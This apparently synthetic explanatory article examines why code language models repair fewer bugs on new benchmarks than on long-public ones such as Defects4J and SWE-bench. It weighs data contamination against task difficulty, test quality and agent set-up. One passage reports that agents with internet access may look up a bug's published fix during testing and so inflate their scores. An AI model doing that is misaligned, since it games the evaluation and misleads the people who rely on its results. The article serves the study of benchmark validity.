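# Why code language models repair fewer bugs on new benchmarks than on long-public ones

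## Bug benchmarks, program repair and the competing explanations

Program repair is the task of producing a code change (a patch) that removes a bug from a program. Researchers built automatic repair tools long before today's language models, but language models now do the task best, either alone or inside an agent, a program that lets the model search and edit files and run commands. Researchers measure progress with bug benchmarks, which are collections of real bugs. Each entry contains the faulty code, the human developers' fix (the reference fix) and a set of tests, at least one of which fails before the fix and passes after it. A model's repair rate is the share of bugs, or of attempts, for which its patch makes the tests pass.

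The same model usually repairs a smaller share of the bugs in a newly collected benchmark than in one that has been public for years. One explanation is data contamination, which some papers call data leakage. Language models train on very large collections of public text and code, and the old bugs and their fixes are in public code, so a model may have seen the answers during training. But old and new benchmarks also differ in how hard the bugs are, how good the tests are and how experimenters run the models. Any of these could lower the score on the newer benchmark, so the lower score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

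### One bug, from crash to score

Apache Commons CSV is a Java library for reading tables in comma-separated text. A program can give the library names for the columns and then ask for any row as a map from column name to value. In an early version this crashed whenever a row had fewer entries than there were column names. The function at fault, slightly simplified, looked like this:

```java
Map<String, String> putIn(Map<String, String> map) {
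    for (Entry<String, Integer> entry : mapping.entrySet()) {
        int col = entry.getValue();
        map.put(entry.getKey(), values[col]);
    }
    return map;
}
```

Here `mapping` holds the position of each named column and `values` holds the entries of the row. With three names and two entries, the loop tries to read a third entry that does not exist, and Java stops with an out-of-bounds error. The developers' test, also simplified, reproduces that situation:

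```java
parser = CSVParser.parse("a,b", DEFAULT.withHeader("A", "B", "C"));
shortRec = parser.iterator().next();
shortRec.toMap();
```

The reference fix puts a length check around the line that fills the map, so that the function skips any column for which the row has no entry:

```java
if (col < values.length) {
    map.put(entry.getKey(), values[col]);
}
```

The current source of the class, the Apache Software Foundation's *CSVRecord.java*, still has this check, in a newer Java style.

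This bug is Csv-6 in the benchmark Defects4J, and *RepairBench* (Silva and Monperrus, 2024), a leaderboard for program repair, uses it for its example prompt. The model receives the faulty function, the code of the failing test and the error message, and must return a corrected function in a single reply. A script extracts the first code block from the reply, and the leaderboard's software compiles the patched library and runs all its tests.

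*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from earlier work for the four possible outcomes. An uncompilable patch is not valid code. A failing patch compiles but fails at least one test. A plausible patch passes every test. A correct patch also behaves the same way as the reference fix, which someone usually has to check by reading the patch.

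Csv-6 shows how a patch can be plausible and still wrong. Its failing test calls `toMap()` without checking the result, so it passes as long as nothing crashes. A patch that stored an empty string for every missing column would pass, but it would behave differently from the reference fix, and a program reading the map could no longer tell a missing entry from an empty one. A patch that deleted the `map.put` line would also pass this test, but it would fail others, because the test file that the Apache Software Foundation publishes also checks the map's contents for complete rows.

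This is a large problem, at least for older tools. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a manual review of all 84 test-passing patches that three pre-language-model tools had produced for Defects4J bugs. The reviewers judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide on the other 12. The review took more than ten full days of work, which partly explains why most repair rates count plausible patches without checking whether they are correct.

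Silva and Monperrus's main measure, Plausible@1, is the probability that a model's first patch passes all the tests. Since a model can answer differently each time, they draw ten patches per bug. If *c* of the ten pass, the estimate for that bug is *c*/10, and the model's score is the average over all bugs. Their second measure, AST Match@1, counts only patches with the same abstract syntax tree as the reference fix, meaning the same code apart from layout. A correct patch that had `values.length > col` in place of `col < values.length` would not count. Neither measure shows whether the model remembered a fix or worked it out. Silva and Monperrus prefer running the tests partly to look beyond superficial memorisation, and this works up to a point, but a remembered fix passes the tests just as well as one that the model worked out.

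### What the three benchmarks contain

*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) introduced the benchmark of the same name with 357 bugs from five Java programs. The current release, version 3.0.1, has 854 active bugs from 17 projects. Many studies use the smaller version 1.2, which has 395 patches. *Dissection of a Bug Dataset* (Sobreira, Durieux and colleagues, 2018) classified those patches by size and type of repair. To enter the benchmark, a bug needs a filed issue, a fix in a single commit (a recorded change to the code) and a test that reliably triggers it. The maintainers then remove unrelated changes from the fix by hand. Most of the bugs were 10 to 15 years old by 2024.

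GitBug-Java is the usual "new" counterpart. To build it, Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus (2024) searched 51,276 commits from January to October 2023 and kept 199 bugs from 55 Java projects. They discarded bugs they could not reproduce offline and changes that only tidied code or added features. More than half of the bugs come from two projects, with 81 from the application traccar and 29 from the library jsoup. Jsoup also supplies 93 bugs to Defects4J. A model could have been trained extensively on jsoup's code but not on the 2023 fixes.

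*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. It kept 2,294 that developers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. An issue is usually a bug report but can be a feature request. The model gets the issue text and the whole codebase, 438,000 lines on average, but not the tests, and has to find the faulty code itself. An attempt counts only if the tests for the issue pass and the tests of existing behaviour still pass.

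Some of these tasks were close to impossible because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks.

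### Three ways of having seen a bug

Public code reaches training data by several routes. Some model developers use ready-made collections such as The Stack, which holds permissively licensed source code in 358 programming languages. Web crawls pick up much of the rest. De Koning and colleagues point out that people copy bug fixes and tests into blogs, academic papers and other repositories, so a fix can enter the training data even when its original commit does not. "The model has seen the bug" can therefore mean three different things, which Csv-6 helps to distinguish.

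The model may have seen some version of the Commons CSV code and so learned what `mapping` and `values` stand for and how the library's developers tend to write. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, stress that finding a project in The Stack does not show that a model has seen a particular fixed file. They expect familiarity with a project to help with repairs and do not regard it as a problem in itself. This seems right, since a programmer who knows a library well also repairs it faster, including when the bug is one that nobody has fixed yet.

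Or the model may have seen the fix. A user reported the crash in the Apache Software Foundation's public ticket *CSVRecord.toMap() fails if row length shorter than header length*, which includes a test almost identical to the one above. The maintainer ggregory committed the repair in *Revision 1589281* on 22 April 2014. Later copies of the library include the length check, so a model trained on one of them has seen the corrected function, but as ordinary code with nothing to mark it as a bug fix.

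Another source of exposure, probably the most damaging, is the benchmark's own copy of each fix. Defects4J provides the faulty and fixed versions of every bug. Because the maintainers prune the fixes, their text can differ from what the developers originally committed. For the 395 bugs of the older core (Csv-6 was added later), the companion site Defects4J Dissection also publishes the differences between the two versions. A model trained on such pages has seen the bug and its fix together, under a label. The label "Csv-6" has no meaning outside the benchmark and writing about it, so a model that could produce the fix from the label alone must have been trained on this kind of material.

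### New to which model?

A benchmark is new only relative to a model's training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training set. Silva and colleagues chose 2023 for GitBug-Java because that year was then after every notable model's cutoff. But Ramos and colleagues list 2024 as the cutoff year of Llama 3.1, StarCoder 2 and Gemma 2, and models current in late 2026 have even later cutoffs. De Koning and colleagues nevertheless describe the GitBug-Java bugs as post-cutoff in a study that includes those three model families, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. A cutoff later than a bug's fix shows only that the fix could have been in the training data.

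A benchmark's release date is also a poor guide to the age of its fixes. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, but Ramos and colleagues found fixes from as early as 2017 in its 300-task Lite subset. Jimenez and colleagues saw from the start that one could keep adding issues from after a model's training date, and SWE-rebench, a later benchmark, does this.

### The causal question

The question is how the same model would do on the same bug if the bug and its fix had never been in its training data. This is different from whether the model can recite the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to giving students the exam problems and solutions in advance, after which they may not memorise the answers but will do better. Conversely, a model might be able to recite the fix for Csv-6 and gain nothing from it, since a length check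 is about the first thing anyone would try.

When researchers compare an old benchmark with a new one, they change both whether the model has seen the fix and what kind of bug it must repair.

| | Model has seen the fix | Model has not seen the fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Old bug** | Likely for many Defects4J bugs and most models | An old public bug that stayed out of the training data; rarely available |
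| **New bug** | Possible for GitBug-Java bugs and a model with a later cutoff | A bug that developers fixed after the model's cutoff |

The usual comparison runs diagonally, from old and seen to new and unseen. Writing R for the repair rate, the drop splits into two parts:

R(old, seen) − R(new, unseen) = [R(old, seen) − R(old, unseen)] + [R(old, unseen) − R(new, unseen)]

The gap between repair rates on old and new bugs combines the effect of the model's exposure to the old bugs in training, called contamination, with the effect of every other difference between the two sets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model repairs 40% of the old bugs and 25% of the new. If it would have repaired 40% of the old bugs without having seen them, contamination explains none of the 15-point drop. If it would have repaired 25%, contamination explains all of it. If it would have repaired 20%, contamination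 adds 20 points, and the new bugs are easier than the old ones. The two observed rates are compatible with all three cases, and the rate that would distinguish them, how often the model repairs old bugs it hasn't seen, is rarely available. Researchers therefore try to approximate it, for instance by rewriting old bugs until they no longer look familiar, or they compare models with different training cutoffs on the same bug.

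There are several competing explanations for the lower repair rates on new benchmarks. The new bugs may be harder, sometimes by design. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes recent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro as putting more weight on challenging, long-running tasks. The choice of tasks alone can change a score substantially. In OpenAI's 2024 trials, GPT-4o's repair rate was 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on the Verified subset, which comes from the same projects.

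The tests may differ as well. Tests that are too strict reject valid patches, while weak ones, like the test for Csv-6, accept wrong patches. A test is too strict, for example, if it calls a new function by a name that the issue never mentions. Prompts and tools matter at least as much. OpenAI's 2024 announcement cites results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite that range from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around the model, so a comparison between benchmarks means little unless the set-up stays the same. RepairBench keeps it the same, using one prompt for 484 Defects4J bugs and 90 GitBug-Java bugs, all confined to a single function.

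Another possible explanation is that agents with access to the internet or to the project's later history look up the published fix while they work. This inflates the score much as contamination does, but it doesn't depend on training, so using recent bugs doesn't prevent it if their fixes are already public when the agent is tested.

These causes also interact. OpenAI reported in 2026 that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to solve it, because they had information that the tests required but the issue description left out. If the tests had not required this missing information, the same exposure might have helped very little. The points a model loses on a new benchmark therefore may not divide neatly into a share due to contamination and a share due to bad tests.

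## Repair rates on old and new benchmarks

The most direct way to measure the drop is to run the same models, with the same prompt or agent, on an old and a new set of bugs. Researchers have done this for single Java functions and for GitHub issues in Python. Nearly every model did worse on the newer bugs, and most lost between a third and a half of their score. Many of the larger drops people quote come from comparing scores that different teams got with different agents, so they are harder to interpret.

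### Defects4J against GitBug-Java

RepairBench offers the cleanest comparison for Java because Silva and Monperrus gave every model the same prompt and scored all the patches the same way. Their results are from 30 September 2024 and cover models that are now long out of date. Plausible@1 counts patches that pass the tests, and AST Match@1 counts only patches with the same code as the reference fix.

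| Model | Plausible@1, Defects4J | Plausible@1, GitBug-Java | AST Match@1, Defects4J | AST Match@1, GitBug-Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.5% | 26.1% | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1% | 18.8% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.3% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.9% | 16.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 26.6% | 17.6% | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 25.5% | 17.3% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
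| Mistral Large | 24.5% | 15.2% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

All seven models passed the tests less often on GitBug-Java, by 8 to 15 percentage points. Their average pass rate fell from 30.2% to 18.3%, a drop of about two fifths.

Exact matches with the developers' fix barely fell, from an average of 8.7% on Defects4J to 7.7% on GitBug-Java. Almost the whole drop comes from patches that pass the tests but differ from that fix. These fell from 21.5% of attempts to 10.7%. If the models were mostly reproducing memorized Defects4J fixes, we would expect exact matches to fall the most. The pattern looks more like the result of easier bugs or looser tests in Defects4J. This evidence is weak, though, because an exact-match rate of 8% on GitBug-Java is about seven bugs, exact matches are more likely when fixes are short, and a model that has partly memorized a fix may write it differently.

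Silva and Monperrus believe that some of Defects4J has leaked into training data, to an unknown extent. They point out that scores of 30% to 40% rule out perfect memorisation. Partial exposure could still raise scores by several points.

The new set is also small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop is 15.4 points, measured on 484 old bugs and 90 new ones. Treating each bug as an independent draw, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between two repair rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, on *n*₁ and *n*₂ bugs, is:

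(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

With *p*₁ = 0.415, *n*₁ = 484, *p*₂ = 0.261 and *n*₂ = 90, the square root is 0.051, so the interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. The 90 new bugs contribute about four fifths of the variance, so adding more old bugs would hardly narrow the interval. For Qwen 2.5, whose drop is 8.2 points, the interval runs from just below zero to 17 points.

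Averaging ten patches per bug removes some noise, so the formula slightly overstates the uncertainty. But bugs from the same project resemble each other, and more than half of the full GitBug-Java set comes from two projects, so the 90 bugs probably carry less information than 90 unrelated ones would, which increases the uncertainty. The agreement between the seven models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same 90 bugs and an unusually hard set would lower all their repair rates.

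### Differences between established benchmarks

Repair rates also vary among older benchmarks. In *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on Defects4J and three other public collections: BugsJS for JavaScript, BugsPHP for PHP and BugsInPy for Python. They generated 15 patches per bug and counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests.

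When the prompt contained only the faulty function, most models did best on Defects4J and all but one did worst on BugsInPy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a first-patch repair rate of 22.7% on Defects4J and 7.6% on BugsInPy. Campos and colleagues found that many of the failed Python patches had wrong indentation, which stops a Python program from running but makes no difference in Java. The gap is therefore not necessarily due to contamination, even though Defects4J is the most famous of the four benchmarks.

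They then tested six of the models on a sample of 100 bugs per benchmark, using RepairBench's template to add the failing test and its error message to the prompt. The gap between the benchmarks nearly disappeared. Averaged over the six models, the first-patch repair rate on these bugs rose from 14.7% without the test information to 35.0% with it for Java, from 7.5% to 34.6% for JavaScript, from 16.1% to 35.2% for PHP, and from 6.5% to 33.4% for Python. Four of the six models now did better on BugsInPy than on Defects4J.

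So a 15-point gap between two benchmarks can come from a formatting problem, and a different prompt can close or reverse it. Campos and colleagues also cite an estimate by other researchers that 0.41% of Defects4J and 11.0% of BugsInPy had leaked into training data. If those figures are right, BugsInPy was harder than Defects4J under the basic prompt despite being more exposed. But all four collections were public before most of the tested models appeared, so this study can't measure repair rates on bugs that no model has seen.

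### How researchers build fresh benchmarks

Programming contests are one easy source of new bugs. ConDefects, which Wu and colleagues published in 2023, pairs faulty contest submissions with corrected versions and contains 1,254 Java and 1,625 Python programs. The contests ran from October 2021 to September 2023, so the bugs were new for models of that time but are not for today's. Contest programs are also short and self-contained, so a model's score on them can differ from its score on Defects4J for reasons unrelated to dates.

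A benchmark stays fresh only if someone keeps adding to it, and for GitHub issues this means automating work that SWE-bench's makers did partly by hand. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues automated it at the cloud company Nebius for *SWE-rebench* (2025). They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 mostly-Python repositories and kept about 153,400 after applying filters much like those of SWE-bench.

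Getting old versions of thousands of programs to run is the hard part. A language model reads each project's documentation and set-up files and writes installation instructions. If the installation fails, the model reads the error log and tries again. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The software then checks each task by running its tests before and after the developers' fix. After these checks, 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories remained. Most of these are for training agents, and the first version of the benchmark used 294 tasks from 169 repositories.

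This procedure checks that a task runs, but not that it is fair. OpenAI had human reviewers check fairness for SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the reviewers' labels to predict whether an issue is clear, whether the tests are correct and how hard the task is. On 413 held-out examples, the model predicted the label for test correctness with 67% accuracy. Its accuracy for clarity was 79%, but always guessing the more common label would have done as well, since that label covers 80% of the examples. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be unsolvable from the issue text and that this can lower scores compared with hand-checked benchmarks.

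Every SWE-rebench task has a date, and the leaderboard flags a result if any of the tasks is older than the model's release. In the original study, each model ran five times inside the same simple agent with the same prompt. SWE-bench-Live, a similar benchmark, began with 1,319 tasks from issues opened since 2024 in 93 repositories.

### The drop on GitHub issues in 2025

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the new tasks. DeepSeek-V3-0324's repair rate fell from 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified to 21.3% on the new tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's from 18.1% to 11.2%, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 11.3% to 9.3%.

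The earlier DeepSeek-V3-1226 is the most informative case because it came out in December 2024, so it can't have trained on fixes from the following spring. Its repair rate fell from 35.2% to 21.9%. The study gives the second figure a standard error of about 1.4 points, but that covers only the variation between runs on the same tasks, and the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. The share of tasks that each model solved at least once in five runs is always a multiple of 1/105, which implies that there were 105 tasks. With 105 tasks, the formula above puts the 13.3-point drop between 4 and 22 points.

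The two DeepSeek releases also give weak evidence about the cause. The March release scored 4.5 points higher than the December one on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on the spring tasks. A real improvement in repair ability should raise both scores, whereas exposure to SWE-bench, or tuning for it, would mainly raise the SWE-bench Verified score. The evidence is weak because the March release also gained 2.6 points on SWE-rebench's tasks from January 2025.

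The reported drop is larger for SWE-bench-Live. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) gives a repair rate of 19.25% for the best combination of agent and model, against 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified with the same settings. The agents did relatively better on new issues from repositories that SWE-bench also uses. The models can't have seen the fixes for these issues, so the advantage could come from familiarity with the projects, or from developers having designed their agents around those repositories.

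### Whether the gap has narrowed

More recent comparisons are less well controlled, because the scores on old and new tasks come from different organisations. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026), nearly all models use a minimal agent with only a command line, while SWE-rebench (2026) uses its own agent. The models' effort settings don't always match either. SWE-rebench's February 2026 results cover 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Its January results cover 48 tasks and come mostly from the news site AI-Radar.

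| Model | SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | SWE-rebench, January 2026 | SWE-rebench, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 37.9% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6% | – | 33.3% |

In these figures, the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 is 26 points or 13, depending on the month. All six models with two SWE-rebench scores improved by 13 to 21 points from January to February. Contamination probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the February tasks were newer. Besides changing the tasks, SWE-rebench's maintainers dropped the worked examples from the prompt and removed a limit of 80 steps per task. For some tasks, they also began giving the model the names and signatures of the functions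 that the tests call. Changing the tasks and rules can therefore move scores by as much as the gap that people attribute to contamination.

The samples are small here too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on 57 tasks, with a confidence interval of about 53% to 78%. The upper end of that interval is just below its score on SWE-bench Verified.

The order of the models changes between the old and new benchmarks, which may be more informative than the averages. Kimi K2.5 is ten points ahead of the older Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, but on the fresh tasks it was six points behind in January and one point ahead in February. MiniMax M2.5 is ahead of GLM-5 on the old benchmark and was behind it in both months. If the new tasks were just harder for every model, the order should stay roughly the same. These reversals suggest that some models have an advantage specific to SWE-bench, though the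 different agents could also favour different models.

The next batch of SWE-rebench was larger, with 110 new Python tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. The technology site TheWinCentral reported that GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest setting, probably on this batch. Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is 20 to 24 points higher. This gap is no smaller in points than the gaps of 2025, but it is only about a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified score, compared with nearly half for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

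SWE-bench Verified is now almost uninformative for the strongest models of late 2026. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, and Vals AI no longer tests new releases on it. Because these scores can hardly rise further, the gap between them and scores on fresh issues will shrink if the latter keep improving, whether or not contamination decreases.

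Models can still score low on unfamiliar code. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of attempts on private company codebases, whereas Vals AI had measured 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so the uncertainty is around 30 points in either direction. Specific Labs also chose those tasks, which include calculating taxes and migrating customers, for their business complexity.

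### SWE-Bench Pro's public and commercial code

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro, released in September 2025, to address both contamination and difficulty. Its tasks are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified. The public part uses repositories with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it under the same terms. Scale AI hoped these licences would discourage companies from training on the code. A commercial part uses private code from start-ups, which should be absent from public training data.

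At launch, GPT-5 had the best score on the public part, 23.3%, but scored about 15% on the commercial part. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from about 23% to about 18%. This is one of the few comparisons in which the tasks have a similar format and the main intended difference is whether the code was ever public. The drops of 5 to 8 points could reflect exposure to the public code, but commercial code may also be harder to work with, for instance because it follows conventions that were not in the model's training data.

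Vals AI measured GPT-5 at 69.0% on SWE-bench Verified, about 46 points above its score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks drew on public repositories, so a model could in principle have seen either set of fixes. SWE-Bench Pro's longer tasks probably account for much of the difference, but SWE-bench had by then circulated for two years, and people had discussed and copied its tasks far more.

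Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that the top score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later judged about 30% of the tasks in that set to be broken. Better models and agents surely explain much of the rise, but the tasks were public throughout those eight months, so newer models may also have trained on them. These causes can't be separated using the top scores alone, because the first and last scores came from different models.

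### New bugs with high scores

Newly written bugs do not always produce low repair scores, and HumanEval-Java is the usual example. Jiang and colleagues introduced it in *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (2023) because they worried that models had already been trained on the existing benchmarks. They translated the 164 short Python problems of HumanEval, a well-known test of code writing, into Java and put bugs into the solutions by hand. The bugs were new, but correct Python solutions to the problems were already public.

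The results site Wizwand lists BoostAPR, a recent repair system, at 84.5% on HumanEval-Java and 24.8% on the 835 bugs of Defects4J 2.0, a difference of about 60 points in favor of the newer benchmark, HumanEval-Java. The gap shows how much the kind of bug matters. Each HumanEval-Java program is a single short function, so the prompt gives the model the whole program, while Defects4J's bugs sit inside large libraries. HumanEval-Java was itself public by the time of this test, so the result doesn't show how well models repair bugs that are absent from their training data.

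In the table above, gpt-oss-120b has nearly equal scores on the old and new tasks, with 33.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 33.3% on the February tasks. It may have gained little from exposure to SWE-bench, or SWE-rebench's agent may suit it better than Vals AI's does, which would hide a drop.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

Using the same prompt or agent on an old benchmark and a new one removes only one of the differences between them. SWE-rebench, for example, draws on far more projects than SWE-bench Verified, and no human has reviewed its tasks.

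The mix of easy and hard tasks alone could produce a gap as large as the one researchers observe. Vals AI groups its SWE-bench Verified results by how long reviewers thought each task would take a human developer. The reviewers expected 455 of the 500 tasks to take less than an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 75% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 43% of those between one and four hours. If a new benchmark had equal numbers of tasks from these three groups, and the model did as well within each group as before, its score would fall from 78% to 69% with no change in what the model had seen.

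A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval, but the interval would still be for the combined effect of all the differences between the benchmarks. Even an advantage clearly specific to SWE-bench could come from developers tuning their models and agents on similar tasks, without the models having seen the benchmark's fixes.

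## Signs that models have seen the benchmark fixes

Researchers can also look for contamination directly, without comparing repair rates. They check whether a benchmark's code is in a known training set, or whether a model has information about the code that its prompt doesn't contain. The weakest sign is that a project appears in a training set. It is stronger evidence if a model predicts the fixed code unusually well or can continue it word for word. A patch identical to the reference fix can be stronger still, and the strongest evidence is a model reproducing the fix when given only a label. None of these signs alone shows how much the exposure raises a model's repair rate.

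### Projects in a known training set

Ramos and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind for bug benchmarks. They began by looking up each benchmark's projects in three versions of The Stack. Each version contained 80% of the Defects4J projects and between 83.3% and 91.7% of the SWE-bench Lite projects. The share of GitBug-Java projects was 61.1% in version 1.0, 42.6% in version 2.0 and 38.9% in version 2.1, which leaves out code whose owners had opted out.

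These are shares of projects, and the share of bugs could be quite different. Two projects supply 110 of GitBug-Java's 199 bugs, so its share of bugs depends heavily on whether The Stack includes those two. A project's presence also doesn't show that a model has seen a given fix. Campos and colleagues cite a leakage estimate of 0.41% for Defects4J, far below 80%. The lookup suggests only that most models have probably seen some version of most Defects4J projects.

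### How well models predict the fixed code

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, it is:

NLL = −(1/*N*) × [ ln P(*x*₁) + ln P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) ]

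If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the NLL would be 0.34. Raising *e* to the power −NLL gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, here 0.71. Perfect prediction gives an NLL of zero. A model should have a lower NLL on text it was trained on, particularly if the training data contained many copies.

Ramos and colleagues computed NLL for nine open models on the files that contain each benchmark's fixes. For comparison, they sampled 250 Java and 250 Python files from 2024 GitHub projects, after filtering out projects that overlapped with older code. They also measured 5-gram accuracy, which is how often a model given the preceding code gets the next five tokens exactly right. The table shows their Java results for seven of the models, with each model's size in billions of parameters after its name.

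| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, GitBug-Java | NLL, new Java code | 5-gram, Defects4J | 5-gram, GitBug-Java | 5-gram, new Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 56% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 64% | 53% | 50% |
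| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 51% | 45% | 41% |

The contrast was largest for codegen-multi, an older model with a 2022 training cutoff. Its NLL on new Java code was 5.63 times its NLL on Defects4J (calculated before rounding). It assigned the correct next token an average probability of about 0.86 in Defects4J files and about 0.43 in new ones. All nine models had a lower NLL on Defects4J than on either of the other Java sets. Model families split text into tokens differently, so their NLL values aren't comparable, and only comparisons within a row are very informative.

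For Llama 3.1 70B, NLL on GitBug-Java was only 1.27 times as high as on Defects4J. Ramos and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models memorise less, since they train on far more text and any one file makes up less of it. This is plausible, but the same table gives some grounds for doubt. The model's NLL on new Java code was nearly twice its NLL on Defects4J. The ratio between GitBug-Java and Defects4J also grows with model size, from 1.16 to 1.27 for the two Llama models, which trained on the same data, and from 1.12 to 1.47 for the two Gemma models, although the larger Gemma also trained on more data. Today's leading models may therefore show a stronger signal than these did. Only their developers can check this, because NLL requires token probabilities that closed models generally don't expose.

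A model can have a low NLL on a benchmark without having seen the fixes. All nine models predicted GitBug-Java files better than new Java code. For codegen-multi, NLL was 0.85 on the new code and 0.58 on GitBug-Java, even though the GitBug-Java fixes date from 2023, after its cutoff. It had probably seen earlier versions of the files, or their code is more conventional. Whatever the cause, it presumably lowers the model's NLL on Defects4J too. The further drop to 0.15 on Defects4J is too large to dismiss, but it may reflect many copies of the files in the training data more than any knowledge of the fixes.

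Averaging over a whole file also makes it hard to detect whether a model has seen the fix. Suppose a file has 4,000 tokens and the fix has 15. If seeing the fix lowered the model's NLL on those 15 tokens from 0.85 to 0, the NLL of the file would fall by 15 × 0.85 / 4,000, or about 0.003, which is too little to show in the table. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on the faulty versions would produce much the same figures.

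### Continuing the code word for word

Ramos and colleagues gave codegen-multi the opening lines of a function from Lang-39, a Defects4J bug in the library Commons Lang. The model reproduced the next twelve lines of the fixed file exactly, including the check for missing entries that repairs the bug and comments such as one about assuming three matches. Nobody could derive the wording of those comments from the code above them, so the model must have seen the function. But later copies of Commons Lang contain the same lines, so the model could have learned them there without being trained on the benchmark.

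The averages are less clear evidence, because models can often predict repetitive code they haven't seen. On new Java code, the nine models got the next five tokens right between 38% and 53% of the time. This is possible even with an average probability of 0.43 per token, because most tokens are close to certain and a few are very hard, so a model that continues with its likeliest guess gets the easy stretches right. The 82% for codegen-multi on Defects4J is therefore a strong signal mainly because the same model got only 48% on new code.

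The measure can also miss memorised code. On a bug from BugsInPy, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the start of a function definition but added a line break, so the tokens no longer matched and the sequence counted as a failure.

### Patches identical to the reference fix

The workshop paper *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Kong, Cheng and Xie, 2025) used prompts designed to make models recall their training data. For over 78% of the bugs that the models corrected, the patch was identical to the reference fix.

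The group's fuller study, from the same year, tests the null hypothesis that the model has not memorised the fix. The researchers pick an event that would be very unlikely if this were true, and reject the hypothesis when the event occurs. Their simplest event is an exact match with the reference fix. On Defects4J, 78.83% of GPT-3.5's correct patches and 87.42% of CodeLlama-7b's were exact matches.

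For their second event, they changed the faulty code so much that the original fix should no longer come up, then checked whether the models still produced it. In Csv-6, for example, one could turn the array `values` into a list, which has no `length` field. A model that still wrote `col < values.length` would be repeating the old fix instead of using the code it was given. GPT-3.5 still produced exactly the original fix for 81.82% of bugs and CodeLlama-7b for 88.24%. This is stronger evidence that the models had seen the fixes than a match on unchanged code, provided that the changes really did rule out the old fix. If a change left the faulty line and its surroundings alone, the old fix could still be the obvious one.

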